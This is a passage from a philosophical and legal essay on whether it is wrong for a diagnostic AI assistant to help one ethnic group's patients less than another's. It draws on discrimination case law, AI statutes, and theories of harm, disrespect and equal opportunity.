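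Hellman and Simons also disagree about whether a policy that is merely stupid fails to treat people as equals. Hellman imagines a university that, for no good reason, prefers applicants who wear glasses. She thinks applicants with good eyesight have merely had bad luck, and that the university has not failed to treat them as equals. Simons finds this unconvincing, because the university can foresee whom the policy will disadvantage and could repeal it. A developer that never thought to check the assistant's accuracy by ethnicity could call the first results bad luck, but it could hardly say that about a second version with the same gap.

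Hellman's *Equality and Unconstitutional Discrimination* identifies a practical drawback of the non-comparative conception. A court that grounds discrimination in what people are independently entitled to has to decide what institutions such as education or marriage properly involve, and write its answer into constitutional law. If it recognised a right to adequate diagnosis, it would have to say what patients are owed, perhaps disease by disease. Under a comparative rule, the court would avoid much of that work because it could use group A's treatment as the standard.

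### "Less favourably" and "unfavourably"

Britain's main discrimination statute, the Equality Act 2010, uses both comparative and absolute wording. Its definition of direct discrimination, in section 13, is comparative. A person discriminates against someone by treating them "less favourably" than that person "treats or would treat others" because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The EU directive at issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019) has a similar definition for employment. Neither definition requires that the victim end up worse off than before. If a shop gave white customers a 20% discount and black customers 10% because of their race, it would discriminate against the black customers even though they paid less than full price.

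Section 15 of the same Act forbids treating a disabled person "unfavourably" because of something that results from her disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The section does not mention how others are treated, and the UK Supreme Court decided *Williams v The Trustees of Swansea University Pension & Assurance Scheme* (2018) on that basis.

Mr Williams, who had Tourette's syndrome and other conditions, retired from Swansea University at 38 because of ill health. He had worked full time for ten years and then reduced his hours because of his disabilities. The university's pension scheme paid him a pension immediately and enhanced it as though he had worked until he was 67. But it calculated the enhancement from his part-time salary. Someone who had worked full time until a sudden heart attack would have received an enhancement based on a full-time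 salary.

An employment tribunal found that the scheme had treated Mr Williams unfavourably, but every higher court disagreed. The Court of Appeal accepted that his pension was "undoubtedly" less favourable than that of an imagined heart-attack patient, but held that this was not enough. In the Supreme Court, Lord Carnwath reasoned that the relevant treatment was the award of a pension, and that there was nothing unfavourable about that. If Mr Williams had been able to work full time, he would have had no immediate pension at 38.

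The court still needed a baseline. It compared Mr Williams's position with the one he would have been in without a disability, but refused to compare him with a person who had a different disability. Langstaff, the judge who heard the first appeal, held that advantageous treatment does not become unfavourable merely because it could have been more advantageous. But he also thought that treatment can count as unfavourable when it leaves someone worse placed than most people would be, which still involves some comparison with other people.

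Parliament had removed the comparison to help disabled people. Under the previous law, courts argued about a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule that turned away a blind man and his guide dog. If they compared him with a sighted man who had a dog, the restaurant had treated both alike. The House of Lords chose that kind of comparison in 2008, and the new wording was meant to reverse the result. The new wording helps the man with the guide dog, who has plainly suffered a disadvantage, but it does little for someone who complains that others received a larger benefit.

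If a rule like section 15 covered ethnicity, a claim by group B's patients would probably fail for the same reason as Mr Williams's, since the assistant has improved their diagnoses. Under section 13 they could compare themselves with group A, but they would also have to show that the assistant treated them worse because of their ethnicity. That would be fairly easy if it used ethnicity directly. If the gap came from sparse medical records, they would more naturally rely on section 19, which covers indirect discrimination. It also compares groups, but it allows the hospital to justify the disadvantage. Reducing misdiagnosis in both groups is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality, and partly about whether the hospital could have bought a system that worked better for group B.

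### Worse than others in American law

American courts read "discriminate" comparatively too. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned workers fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court took discriminating against a person to mean treating that individual worse than others who are similarly situated. The Court stressed the word "individual", so an employer who fires a woman for not being feminine enough cannot defend himself by also firing men for not being masculine enough. By the same logic, an average gain for a group would not excuse worse treatment of one of its members.

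In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker who challenges a transfer as discriminatory must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of her employment, but that the harm need not be significant. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said that her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule and the use of an unmarked car. The lower courts had ruled against her because they did not consider the disadvantage significant.

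A worker who has gained can still have grounds to complain, although "some harm" sounds like absolute harm and it was natural to compare Muldrow's new job with her old one. If an employer gave men a 10% pay rise and women 5% because of their sex, the women would earn more than before, but the employer would still be discriminating against them in pay. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), a case about partnership in a law firm, the Court held that an employer may not hand out a benefit of employment in a discriminatory way even if it had no duty to provide the benefit.

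Title VII covers workers rather than patients, so these cases are only a guide to how courts might approach group B. They also concern deliberate treatment. Gaps with other causes fall under disparate impact, the American name for indirect discrimination, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs* and Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Workers must first show that a practice disproportionately affects their group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. The workers can still win if they identify a less disproportionate alternative and the employer refuses to adopt it. The test therefore starts with a comparison between groups, and may also compare the practice with an alternative the employer could have used.

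The federal government has largely turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules from its own regulations for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate-impact test in Title VII remains law. Some opponents think the doctrine conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it encourages employers to change their practices to reduce racial disparities. Hellman and Simons both reject that argument. In their view, a developer should be free to collect more of group B's records precisely because they are group B's.

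### Laws written for algorithms

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition was comparative, so it did not rule out a complaint from a group that had gained. But the word "unlawful" made it depend on other laws, much as a moralised definition depends on a theory of what is wrong. A developer could not determine from the definition alone whether a 15-point gap was acceptable.

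The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, the business news site CFO Dive reported. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The following month Colorado replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" and, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes, the duty of care.

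Their replacement is mainly a set of duties to inform people, explain decisions and offer human review after an "adverse outcome". That phrase can cover people who gain less than others, because it includes both refusals and prices or other terms that are materially less favourable than "similarly situated consumers" get. A borrower who receives a loan at a worse rate than comparable borrowers may therefore have an adverse outcome, even though she is better off with the loan than without it. The worse terms must be reasonably likely to restrict, delay or fundamentally alter her access to the service. She does not have to show that her race or sex affected the terms, because the duty is to explain the decision, not to avoid discriminating.

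Colorado's existing discrimination law still determines whether the decision was discriminatory, and both developers and users of AI can be liable under it. The new duties probably would not apply to the diagnostic assistant anyway, because medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration are exempt, as are most health-care providers. These exemptions do not affect the section on liability for discrimination.

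Other states differ on whether a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law without intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. An Illinois amendment that took effect the same month forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers. If an AI tool for training staff helped all of a company's workers but helped one ethnic group less because there was little data on that group, a claim by that group would have little chance under the Texas rule and a better chance under the Illinois rule.

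### Extending the benefit or withdrawing it

If the wrong is comparative, a court can cure it by making the favoured group worse off. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984). Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, applied for a Social Security benefit as the husband of a retired worker. The government reduced the benefit to zero because he had a public pension, although a woman in his position would have kept it under a temporary exception. Congress had anticipated a challenge and provided that if a court struck down the exception, the women it protected would lose the benefit too, so Mathews could not gain any money by winning.

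The government argued that Mathews therefore had nothing to sue about. The Court disagreed, holding that his right was to equal treatment, not to any particular amount of money, and that withdrawing the benefit from women would respect that right as fully as extending it to men. It added that discrimination can do serious harm apart from money by marking people as inferior. This reasoning clearly endorses the comparative conception, though Mathews lost because the Court found the temporary exception justified.

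In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court levelled down. An American mother who had lived in the United States for only a year could pass on citizenship to a child born abroad and outside marriage, while a father had to have lived there much longer. The Court found this unconstitutional, but it applied the longer requirement to mothers in future cases, so the man who had brought the case gained nothing. It acknowledged that courts usually extend a benefit, but thought Congress would not have wanted fathers to get the shorter period.

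Withdrawing a benefit from everyone can itself be suspect. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after courts had ordered it to desegregate them. Simons notes that closing the pools to both races might seem to cure the inequality, but that denying everyone a benefit for a racist reason could plausibly be a comparative injustice as well. It would likewise matter whether a hospital dropped the assistant because it could not fix the gap or because it did not want to spend money on group B.

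Legislatures sometimes forbid levelling down. The US Equal Pay Act forbids an employer who has paid women less for the same work to "reduce the wage rate of any employee" in order to comply. If a man earns $30 an hour and a woman $25 for equal work, the employer must raise her pay to $30. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has a similar rule. Simons uses these statutes to show that a comparative right can still entitle someone to a specific result. The woman's entitlement depends on the man's wage, but it is fixed at $30 because the employer cannot cut his pay to comply.

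EU courts reach a similar result, at least for a time. Austria gave all employees 13 public holidays and members of certain Protestant churches and the Old Catholic Church a fourteenth, Good Friday. Members who worked that day received extra pay. Markus Achatzi, who worked for a private detective agency and belonged to none of these churches, sued for €109.09 for working on Good Friday in 2015. The special rule had not made him worse off, since without it he would have worked that day for the same wage. The Court of Justice still found direct discrimination on grounds of religion.

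McCrea (2019), a law professor, quotes the rule on remedies that the Court of Justice of the European Union applied to Austria's Good Friday holiday. National courts must give the disadvantaged group "the same arrangements" as the favoured one until the legislature acts, provided there is "a valid point of reference". The holiday was such a reference point. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-193/17 Cresco Investigation GmbH v Markus Achatzi* (2019), the duty would last until Austria amended its law "to restore equal treatment". The court left Austria free to do that by extending the holiday to the disadvantaged group or by withdrawing it from the favoured one.

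Austria levelled down within weeks. *No additional public holiday pay for working on Good Friday* (Eichmeyer and Andréewitch, 2019) explains that Austria repealed the Good Friday holiday and let every employee choose one "personal holiday" a year without the employer's consent, but the day came out of their existing leave. The church members lost a holiday and nobody else gained one, though employees had more freedom to choose a date. A Dutch commentator called the case a good example of levelling up, in which a small minority had won an extra day for everyone, but that describes only the court's temporary remedy. Even under that remedy, employees could get back pay only if they had asked for Good Friday off and their employer had refused. The Austrian Supreme Court therefore sent the case back to find out whether Mr Achatzi had asked for the day off, even though the law had reserved the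 holiday for the church members.

Group A's 90% accuracy could serve as a point of reference for group B, but the hospital cannot extend accuracy as easily as an employer can give everyone Friday off. If nobody has built software that is 90% accurate for group B, the hospital cannot provide it. The hospital can always switch the assistant off, or a court might order it to provide something else, such as a second doctor's opinion.

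## What could make it wrong to help a group less

Group B's patients gain less than group A's, but this comparison doesn't explain why it would be wrong to give them less. Most philosophers of discrimination say that discrimination is wrong because it harms people, shows them disrespect, or makes them unequal. Each answer gives a condition we can apply to the diagnostic assistant. The results depend on how the gap arose, so we will consider three developers.

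Three developers sell the same assistant, with its 15-point accuracy gap between the groups. The prejudiced developer despises group B and deliberately spends nothing on its medical records. The negligent developer has nothing against group B, but never thinks to check how well the software works for its patients. Either of them could have built the unbiased assistant, with 85% accuracy in both groups, for the same money. The diligent developer does everything possible, but nobody could obtain the data needed to raise accuracy for group B above 75%.

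### Harm

According to Lippert-Rasmussen's generic harm-based account, which Bengtson quotes in *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, discrimination is wrong, when it is, only because it makes people worse off than they would have been in "some suitable alternative situation" without it. If the alternative is no assistant at all, none of the three developers has wronged group B. If it is the best assistant the developer could have built, the prejudiced and negligent developers have each left accuracy for group B 10 percentage points lower than it would have been, and the diligent developer has not lowered it. Motives make no difference in themselves on this account, so prejudice and neglect are equally wrong when they do the same harm.

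In Lippert-Rasmussen's own version, a harm also matters more the worse off its victim is, with some adjustment for what people deserve. Suppose a developer could replace the assistant with one that is 80% accurate for everyone. For every 100 patients in each group, group A would lose 10 correct diagnoses and group B would gain 5. This would be a net loss if all patients counted equally, but an improvement if a correct diagnosis in group B counted more than twice as much as one in group A. The weights depend on how well people's lives go overall, so they would favour group A if it were the poorer group. Bengtson thinks this helps to explain why ordinary discrimination seems worse than affirmative action, because ordinary discrimination usually harms people who are already badly off, and losing the same resources tends to reduce their welfare more.

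Harm can also build up over many acts that each do little damage. Lippert-Rasmussen and the philosopher Richard Arneson both count contributing to a group's disadvantage among the harms of discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that one person's contribution may be too small to make any difference. This objection has force when the discriminator is a single shopkeeper, but less when it is a developer whose software diagnoses patients in hundreds of hospitals.

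### Discrimination that harms nobody

One of Slavny and Parr's two objections to the harm-based account in *Harmless Discrimination*, the "conditions objection", is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. The case of the Jewish academic who prospered after a German university drove him out doesn't show this clearly, because his employer had every reason to expect harm and was contributing to a persecution that harmed many others. So they invent Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who doesn't want to be around students with dark skin. She has read *Born Free and Equal?* and believes it would be wrong to harm them. Whenever she rejects such applicants for racist reasons, she arranges extra places for them at Oxford, which would not otherwise have admitted them. The applicants like both universities equally, nobody else loses a place, and she hides what she is doing so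 well that it doesn't encourage anyone else to discriminate.

Slavny and Parr change the story to address the objection that losing the Cambridge place is a local harm, for which Oxford merely compensates. In the new version, Helen rejects nobody and gives these applicants the option of Oxford as well. In a final version, the applicants prefer Oxford, so they gain from her prejudice and lose nothing. Slavny and Parr think she still wrongs them, because she acts from a desire to avoid their company. If so, the wrong doesn't require comparative disadvantage either, since Helen's applicants get an option that others don't.

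The case most like the assistant is Slavny and Parr's racist millionaire. He gives money to people he picks at random from the phone book but discards some names on racist grounds. Slavny and Parr say he does not harm the people whose names he discards. Thomsen, in *No Disrespect*, replies that he does harm them, because they would otherwise have received the money. The two sides use different baselines, as people do when they argue about whether group B has lost 10 points or gained 15.

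Slavny and Parr's "explanation objection" applies even when there is harm. Suppose Helen rejects the applicants and doesn't find them places at Oxford. The lost education is clearly part of what is wrong. But they point out that she acts for the same reason as in the harmless case, so whatever was wrong with that case is also wrong with this one. They also suspect that most people would condemn her before hearing whether anyone was harmed. The objection counts somewhat against the harm-based verdict on the assistant. The prejudiced and negligent developers deprive group B of the same 10 points, yet most people would think the prejudiced developer had done something worse.

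### Four defences of the harm-based account

Defenders can say that Helen's acts are permissible and that only her character repels us. Many philosophers think that people's reasons usually affect how we should judge them, not whether their acts are permissible. For example, saving a drowning man is permissible even if the rescuer does it in the hope of a reward. Slavny and Parr reply with the case of a woman whose family will die unless she robs a post office. The threat would justify the robbery, but they think she acts wrongly if she ignores the threat and robs the post office for the thrill. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of the general view about reasons, treats discrimination as an exception to it.

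Thomsen prefers to blame Helen's character, and he tests this explanation by changing her motive. In his version she has no racial prejudice and gives every applicant's interests their full weight, but she makes the same offers to win a drunken bet that she can subvert admissions along racial lines without anyone noticing. He finds this about as troubling as the original. The comparison suggests that part of the unease comes from an official abusing her position. It is weaker evidence that disrespect plays no part, because sorting applicants by race for a bet could seem disrespectful too.

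Another defence of the harm-based account is to count the insult itself as a harm, as Berndt does with bad attitudes. An event can perhaps harm someone who neither knows nor cares about it. Slavny and Parr imagine a philosopher who spends ten years on a brilliant book, loses interest in it, and never learns that a colleague has destroyed the manuscript. But they object that if every affront to someone's equal worth is a harm, the harm-based account no longer differs from its rivals, because its defenders would be accepting that disrespect makes discrimination wrong and only calling the disrespect a harm.

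Arneson suggests appealing to a rule against all discrimination. Discrimination is usually harmful, and people are bad at identifying the exceptions, so the rule would do less harm than letting everyone judge case by case. Helen breaks that rule even though she harms nobody. Similarly, if developers were required to test medical software on every group it will serve, a developer who skipped the tests could be acting wrongly even if the tests would have changed nothing. This is a good reason to have such rules, but a weaker explanation of why Helen's treatment of her applicants is wrong, because the harm that justifies the rule happens to other people.

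According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Shu Ishida's defence is that discrimination harms its victims because people have a reasonable preference not to suffer it, and frustrating that preference sets back one aspect of their well-being. But the harm can't be what makes the preference reasonable, since the preference is supposed to explain the harm. If something else makes it reasonable, that may be what makes discrimination wrong, rather than the harm.

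Arneson has also attacked the claim that a bad motive can make a harmless act wrong. Suppose he sticks pins into a doll of Justin Bieber out of unjustified hostility, knowing that it will do Bieber no harm. That might be stupid, but Arneson doesn't think it is wrong. Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees about the doll. He argues that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if there is some probability that the act will affect its target. The effect doesn't have to be harmful, and the agent need only believe that the probability exists. Suppose a hiring committee resolves to discriminate against a Hispanic applicant only if the sun shines on the day they read her application. Parr thinks they wrong her even if it rains.

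This answer creates a problem for an earlier example by Parr and Slavny, in which a man votes against a job candidate because of her skin colour although he knows that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. His vote has no chance of affecting her, unless receiving a hostile vote is itself an effect. Parr's condition fits software well, however. The prejudiced developer's product diagnoses actual members of group B, so the contempt behind it affects them. A developer who held the same views but sold only in a country where nobody belonged to group B would be more like Arneson with his doll.

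### Discounting people's interests

If Helen does wrong her applicants, the obvious explanation is that she disrespects them. Larry Alexander originally traced such disrespect to a false belief that the victim has less moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen objected with an example of two scientists who do the same painful experiments on animals, in a world where animals matter as much as people. One scientist wrongly believes that animals matter less, while the other knows that they matter equally and goes ahead anyway. The second scientist has no false belief about the animals' moral worth, but seems no better than the first and may be worse.

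Eidelson's theory avoids this problem because it concerns how people deliberate. It holds that respecting people as equals requires giving their interests the same weight as anyone else's unless there is a good reason not to. Discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows a failure to do this. Both scientists fail, and Eidelson thinks the one who knows better also shows contempt. Someone who never considers a group's interests has also failed to give them weight, so discrimination can be wrong in this way without hatred.

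The test of whether a developer disrespects a group is how it would choose between that group and another. Suppose a month of engineering could prevent either 100 misdiagnoses in group A or 150 equally serious ones in group B. A developer that weighs everyone's interests equally will spend the month on group B, but one that counts a misdiagnosis in group B as half as important will compare 100 with 75 and choose group A. If the month could instead prevent 150 misdiagnoses in group A or 100 in group B, the developer could choose group A without discounting group B's interests. A gap in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence of disrespect, and the developer's budgets and meeting notes would be better evidence.

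Thomsen adds that an employer might value one group of applicants correctly and wildly overvalue another, which would leave the first group as badly placed as if the employer had undervalued it. He therefore defines disrespect as giving some people's interests a smaller share of their real weight than one gives other people's. This makes disrespect partly comparative, and it covers a developer who has nothing against group B but thinks of group A's patients as special.

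Thomsen rejects the theory even in this improved form. In one of his examples, Adam is deciding whom to invite to a study group. He gives less weight to Fatima's interests because she is Arab, but he also enjoys the company of Arabs. These two biases cancel out exactly, and he invites her. Thomsen sees a fault in how Adam thinks but nothing wrong with the invitation. A developer could likewise care less about group B's patients and still build them an equally good assistant because they are a profitable market. It would be odd to say the patients had a complaint about the product.

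Knight argues that discrimination can also be unjust without any disrespect. In Knight's example, employers refuse to hire members of a certain racial group for unskilled jobs because they think its members are too good for such work. Their belief dates from a time when the group worked mainly in skilled trades, which have since disappeared. The employers would rather leave the jobs empty, and the group becomes destitute. Similarly, a developer might leave group B's medical records out of the training data to protect a community that earlier researchers had exploited, and group B's patients would then get worse diagnoses.

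### Demeaning people

Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people, an act must express that they are not of equal moral worth, and it must come from someone in a superior social position. History and social convention determine what an act expresses, not the discriminator's intentions or the victims' feelings. This is why sorting people by race is demeaning in many situations where sorting them by the first letter of their names would merely be odd.

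An act can demean people without leaving them materially worse off. *Relational and Distributive Discrimination* (Dinur, 2022) describes prisons in apartheid South Africa that gave white inmates long trousers and black inmates short ones, presumably to make the black prisoners look like children. Dinur notes that the shorts may even have given them a material advantage.

Secret acts can be demeaning too. Hellman's example is an employer who prefers men and passes over women for a job without telling anyone why. Bengtson explains in *Is Discrimination Harmful?* that such an act is demeaning as long as it would express contempt if people knew about it. The prejudiced developer would therefore demean group B even if the budget decisions never became public. The negligent developer is harder to judge. If doctors have a long history of dismissing group B's symptoms, selling software that nobody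 has tested on its members could well express that they matter less. The same oversight would not express this if group B were people with green eyes.

The condition about social position seems too strict. The philosopher Sophia Moreau points out that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, though neither has power over the other. More fundamentally, social meaning may not matter in its own right. A tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means, and hurts nobody, hasn't obviously done anything wrong. If the tourist knew, or if the word caused pain, disrespect or harm could explain the wrong, rather than social meaning.

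Hellman explains indirect discrimination differently. She thinks it can be wrong because it compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose group B's records are thin because hospitals used to turn its members away. A developer who trains on those records carries the effects of that exclusion into a new technology. This account fits the assistant better than the charge that it demeans people, but it isn't clear that the assistant makes the old injustice worse. The assistant reduces misdiagnoses in group B while widening the gap between the groups, so it compounds the injustice only if part of the injustice was that group B fared worse than group A.

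### Unequal opportunities

Shlomi Segall thinks that discrimination is bad "because and only because it undermines equality of opportunity". He means people's opportunities for welfare in general, not their chances of getting a particular job. If the groups were otherwise equally well off, the assistant undermines this equality whichever developer made it, because group B's patients have worse prospects through no choice of their own. But if group B was already much better off in other ways, the 15-point gap might bring the two groups closer together, and Segall would then have no objection to it.

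Moreau challenges theories like Segall's with the example of a country that lets restaurants turn away customers because of their religion, as long as every area has the same number of restaurants for each faith. Everyone has the same number of places to eat, but the arrangement seems plainly unjust. Segall replies that equal exclusion of this kind isn't discrimination in the bad sense. Knight finds this unconvincing, partly because people would lose self-respect.

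Knight then offers an example that is harder to reconcile with the view that discrimination is unjust because it makes opportunities unequal. Smith, Jones and Brown are part-time magistrates of different races, and each has a claim to a cash award that another of them must decide. Smith denies Jones the award because of his race, Jones does the same to Brown, and Brown does the same to Smith. Each would have granted an identical claim from someone of another race. All three lose the same sum and want it equally, so their opportunities remain equal. If that view is right, nothing unjust has happened. Medical software could produce the same pattern if three diagnostic tools each failed a different ethnic group equally often. The groups would remain equal, but each would get worse care than it could have had.

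Looking at absolute losses and giving priority to the worst off can't always explain why it is wrong to help a group less. In Knight's counterexample, a university admissions tutor has to choose between two equally well-off applicants and rejects one because of her race. The rejected applicant is a strong character and suffers no psychological harm. Only one applicant was going to gain a place, and neither started out worse off, so a theory concerned only with how the worst off fare can't explain why the decision was unjust. Equality of opportunity explains it easily, because she lost her chance on account of something she didn't choose.

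Knight proposes combining the comparative and absolute accounts, so that discrimination is unjust if it unjustly disadvantages people in either sense. The absolute part covers the magistrates and the comparative part covers the tutor. The prejudiced and negligent developers fail both tests, while the diligent developer fails only the comparative one.

Critics could object that this makes racism just one more source of unequal opportunity. Knight answers that race is an especially bad reason for treating people differently because both considerations tend to count against it. People don't choose their race, and racial discrimination usually lowers the welfare of people who are already badly off. However, Knight does not say how to weigh comparative against absolute disadvantage when they conflict. Helen's applicants are also not disadvantaged in either sense, so anyone who thinks she wrongs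 them will need to appeal to disrespect as well.

### Unequal standing

Equality can also concern how people stand in relation to each other, regardless of what each receives. Dinur argues that discrimination comes in two forms, one for each kind of equality, and that either can occur without the other. A segregated public swimming pool can degrade people even if the segregation has no significant effect on who gets what. A health-care policy based on incorrect information about a minority's medical needs can distribute care unjustly without placing anyone in an inferior position. The negligent developer's assistant looks much like that health-care policy.

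Moreau holds that discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as equals. It can do this by subordinating their group, denying them "deliberative freedom" or denying them a basic good, and any one of these is enough. A group is subordinated when it has less power and authority than others and faces more contempt, while social arrangements make this seem normal. Moreau's example of such an arrangement is dividing public toilets by gender, which suits most people and makes anyone who doesn't fit look like the exception. A diagnostic assistant could have a similar effect if it learned to treat group A's symptoms as the standard form of a disease and group B's as oddities.

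Deliberative freedom is the freedom to make decisions about one's life without always having to treat a trait such as one's race as a drawback. A patient in group B loses a little of this freedom if she has to ask herself whether the software works for people like her before trusting a diagnosis. A basic good is something a person needs in order to be, and be seen as, a full and equal member of society. Adequate medical care could be a basic good, but comparing group B's 75% accuracy with group A's 90% isn't enough to show whether 75% is adequate.

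Some critics think that subordination explains all three of Moreau's wrongs. Having to keep one's race in mind is oppressive mainly when race matters almost everywhere, and missing out on a good damages a person's standing most when her group already ranks low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that one can then ask whether subordination is wrong because it harms people or because it disrespects them, which brings back the original dispute.

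### A discriminator with no attitudes

The assistant neither respects nor despises anyone. This doesn't matter for theories based on harm or unequal opportunity, which require only that people end up worse off or behind others. But Eidelson's theory requires someone who deliberates, and the obvious candidates are the people who chose the data, tested the software and decided to release it.

Moreau argues that indirect discrimination can wrong people in the way that negligence does. Someone who unintentionally causes a group an unjustified disadvantage may still have failed to treat its interests as equally important. On this view, it matters whether the developer was careless about only some groups. A developer who tested the software thoroughly on group A and never on group B took group A's safety more seriously, whereas testing it on nobody would have been reckless toward everyone without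 giving either group's interests more weight.

How much we should blame developers depends on what they believed and why. Thomsen gives a rough scale of blame for disrespectful people in general, which carries over to software developers. A developer who relied on respected research that wrongly found a disease to look the same in both groups was unlucky. One who accepted weak evidence because testing would be expensive, or who never considered the matter, deserves some blame. One who knew that group B's patients mattered just as much and ignored them anyway deserves the most. Eidelson would treat at least some of these differences as affecting how wrong the act was, while for Thomsen they affect only what we should think of the developer.

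Releasing an assistant with a known gap is not in itself disrespectful. If the diligent developer held it back, group B's patients would miss out on a 15-point improvement, so someone who gave those patients' interests full weight might well release it.

Responsibility may also be divided among so many parties that none of them has shown disrespect. One company compiles the records, another trains the model and the hospital buys the result. Each might reasonably assume that one of the others had checked the model's accuracy for group B. Under a theory that requires disrespect in somebody's deliberation, there might then be no wrongdoer, even though the patients would be served just as badly.

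In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen gives automated systems' lack of attitudes as one reason to doubt that disrespect explains why discrimination by these systems is bad. He argues that indirect algorithmic discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. He leaves open whether anything else could make it bad, though he thinks the main rival theories face powerful objections.

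Thomsen argues against treating the gap itself as the problem, using the example of a hospital whose software classifies tumours with 99% accuracy for a majority group and 95% for a minority. If nobody can improve the minority's figure, the hospital can equalise the two only by misdiagnosing more of the majority, and Thomsen sees nothing good in that. As with the diagnostic assistant, the software harms the minority if retraining could raise their accuracy without making the majority worse off, but not if nothing could raise it.

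It is difficult to see how failing to retrain does any harm when the minority can gain only if the majority loses, because retraining might then change who receives the wrong diagnoses without reducing their number. Thomsen answers that the same mistake can do more damage to some people than to others. With 100 patients in each group, the diagnostic assistant makes 10 mistakes in group A and 25 in group B. Suppose retraining could change this to 15 and 20, leaving the total at 35. If a mistake does twice as much damage in group B, perhaps because fewer of its members can afford a second opinion, retraining would reduce the damage from 60 units to 55.

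Unequal treatment can also itself cause harm. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses software to diagnose the majority and flips a coin for the minority. Minority patients would be misdiagnosed more often, but those who found out would also reasonably feel humiliated, and other people might conclude that minority patients matter less. He thinks indirect discrimination can have these effects too. Even the diligent developer's assistant could therefore harm group B, if news of the gap made its members stop trusting the hospital. Developers would then have a reason to narrow the gap until the loss of accuracy did more harm than the remaining inequality.

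Thomsen's argument works well for the negligent developer, whose mistake matters mainly because patients get worse diagnoses than they could have had. It is less complete for the coin-flipping hospital. The patients' humiliation is a harm, but it seems reasonable partly because of what the coin flip shows about how the hospital values them, which is closer to Hellman's and Eidelson's views.

### Verdicts on the three developers

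The table applies when group B is also the worse-off group in society and the suitable alternative is the best assistant the developer could have built.

| What makes discrimination wrong | Gap from prejudice | Gap from neglect | Gap from data nobody could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong: group B loses 10 points | Wrong: group B loses 10 points | Not wrong, unless the gap itself causes humiliation or mistrust |
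| Discounting people's interests | Wrong | Wrong if the developer took more care over group A | Not wrong |
| Demeaning people | Wrong, even in secret | Wrong if, given group B's history, the neglect expresses that its members matter less | Probably not wrong |
| Unequal opportunity | Bad: group B is 15 points behind | Equally bad | Equally bad |
| Subordination, or loss of deliberative freedom or a basic good | Wrong | Wrong if the developer treated group B's interests as less important | Probably not wrong, though the gap may still lower group B's standing |
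| Comparative or absolute disadvantage | Unjust on both counts | Unjust on both counts | Unjust on the comparative count only |

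## Whether helping some less can be worse than helping no one

The developer of the diagnostic assistant has a simple answer to its critics. Nobody had to build the assistant, and group B's patients get better diagnoses because somebody did. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The developer may permissibly release no assistant.
2. Releasing the assistant leaves everyone in group B better off than releasing none.
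3. An act does not wrong a person if it leaves her better off than some permissible alternative would have.
4. So releasing the assistant does not wrong anyone in group B.

None of the steps depends on the developer's motives, so if the argument works, even the prejudiced developer wrongs nobody. The same is true of the donor who gives less to orphans of one race, since he could have kept his money. Most people will suspect that one of the premises is false, but it is harder to say which.

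### The nonworseness claim

The third premise comes from a debate about exploitation. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer imagined someone defending an unfair deal that benefits both sides. This person argues that he had a right not to make any deal, and that the other person is better off with this one than with none, so making it can't be seriously wrong. Wertheimer called this defence the "nonworseness claim". He rejected it, as Faraci points out in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, but others have used it to defend sweatshops, on the grounds that a factory owner who pays very low wages still does more for poor workers than a company that never hires any of them.

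The usual version of the claim is narrower than premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), it covers only dealings that both sides consent to and that harm nobody else. Consent could matter a lot. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong, because there is good reason to think the exploited people's consent is valid. But group B's patients may not know that the hospital uses an assistant, let alone that it works less well for them. The developer's argument would be stronger if the hospital told them both things and they still preferred a doctor using the assistant to a doctor working alone.

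Even informed consent might not be enough. Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski, who defend sweatshops, think that workers who accept a job can waive any further duty the employer would have had to them. Faraci replies that if I owe you $100 and offer $50, and you take it because you have no way of getting the rest, I still owe you $50. This is a good reply when there is a debt, but the developer denies owing group B anything.

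### Whether the developer may release nothing

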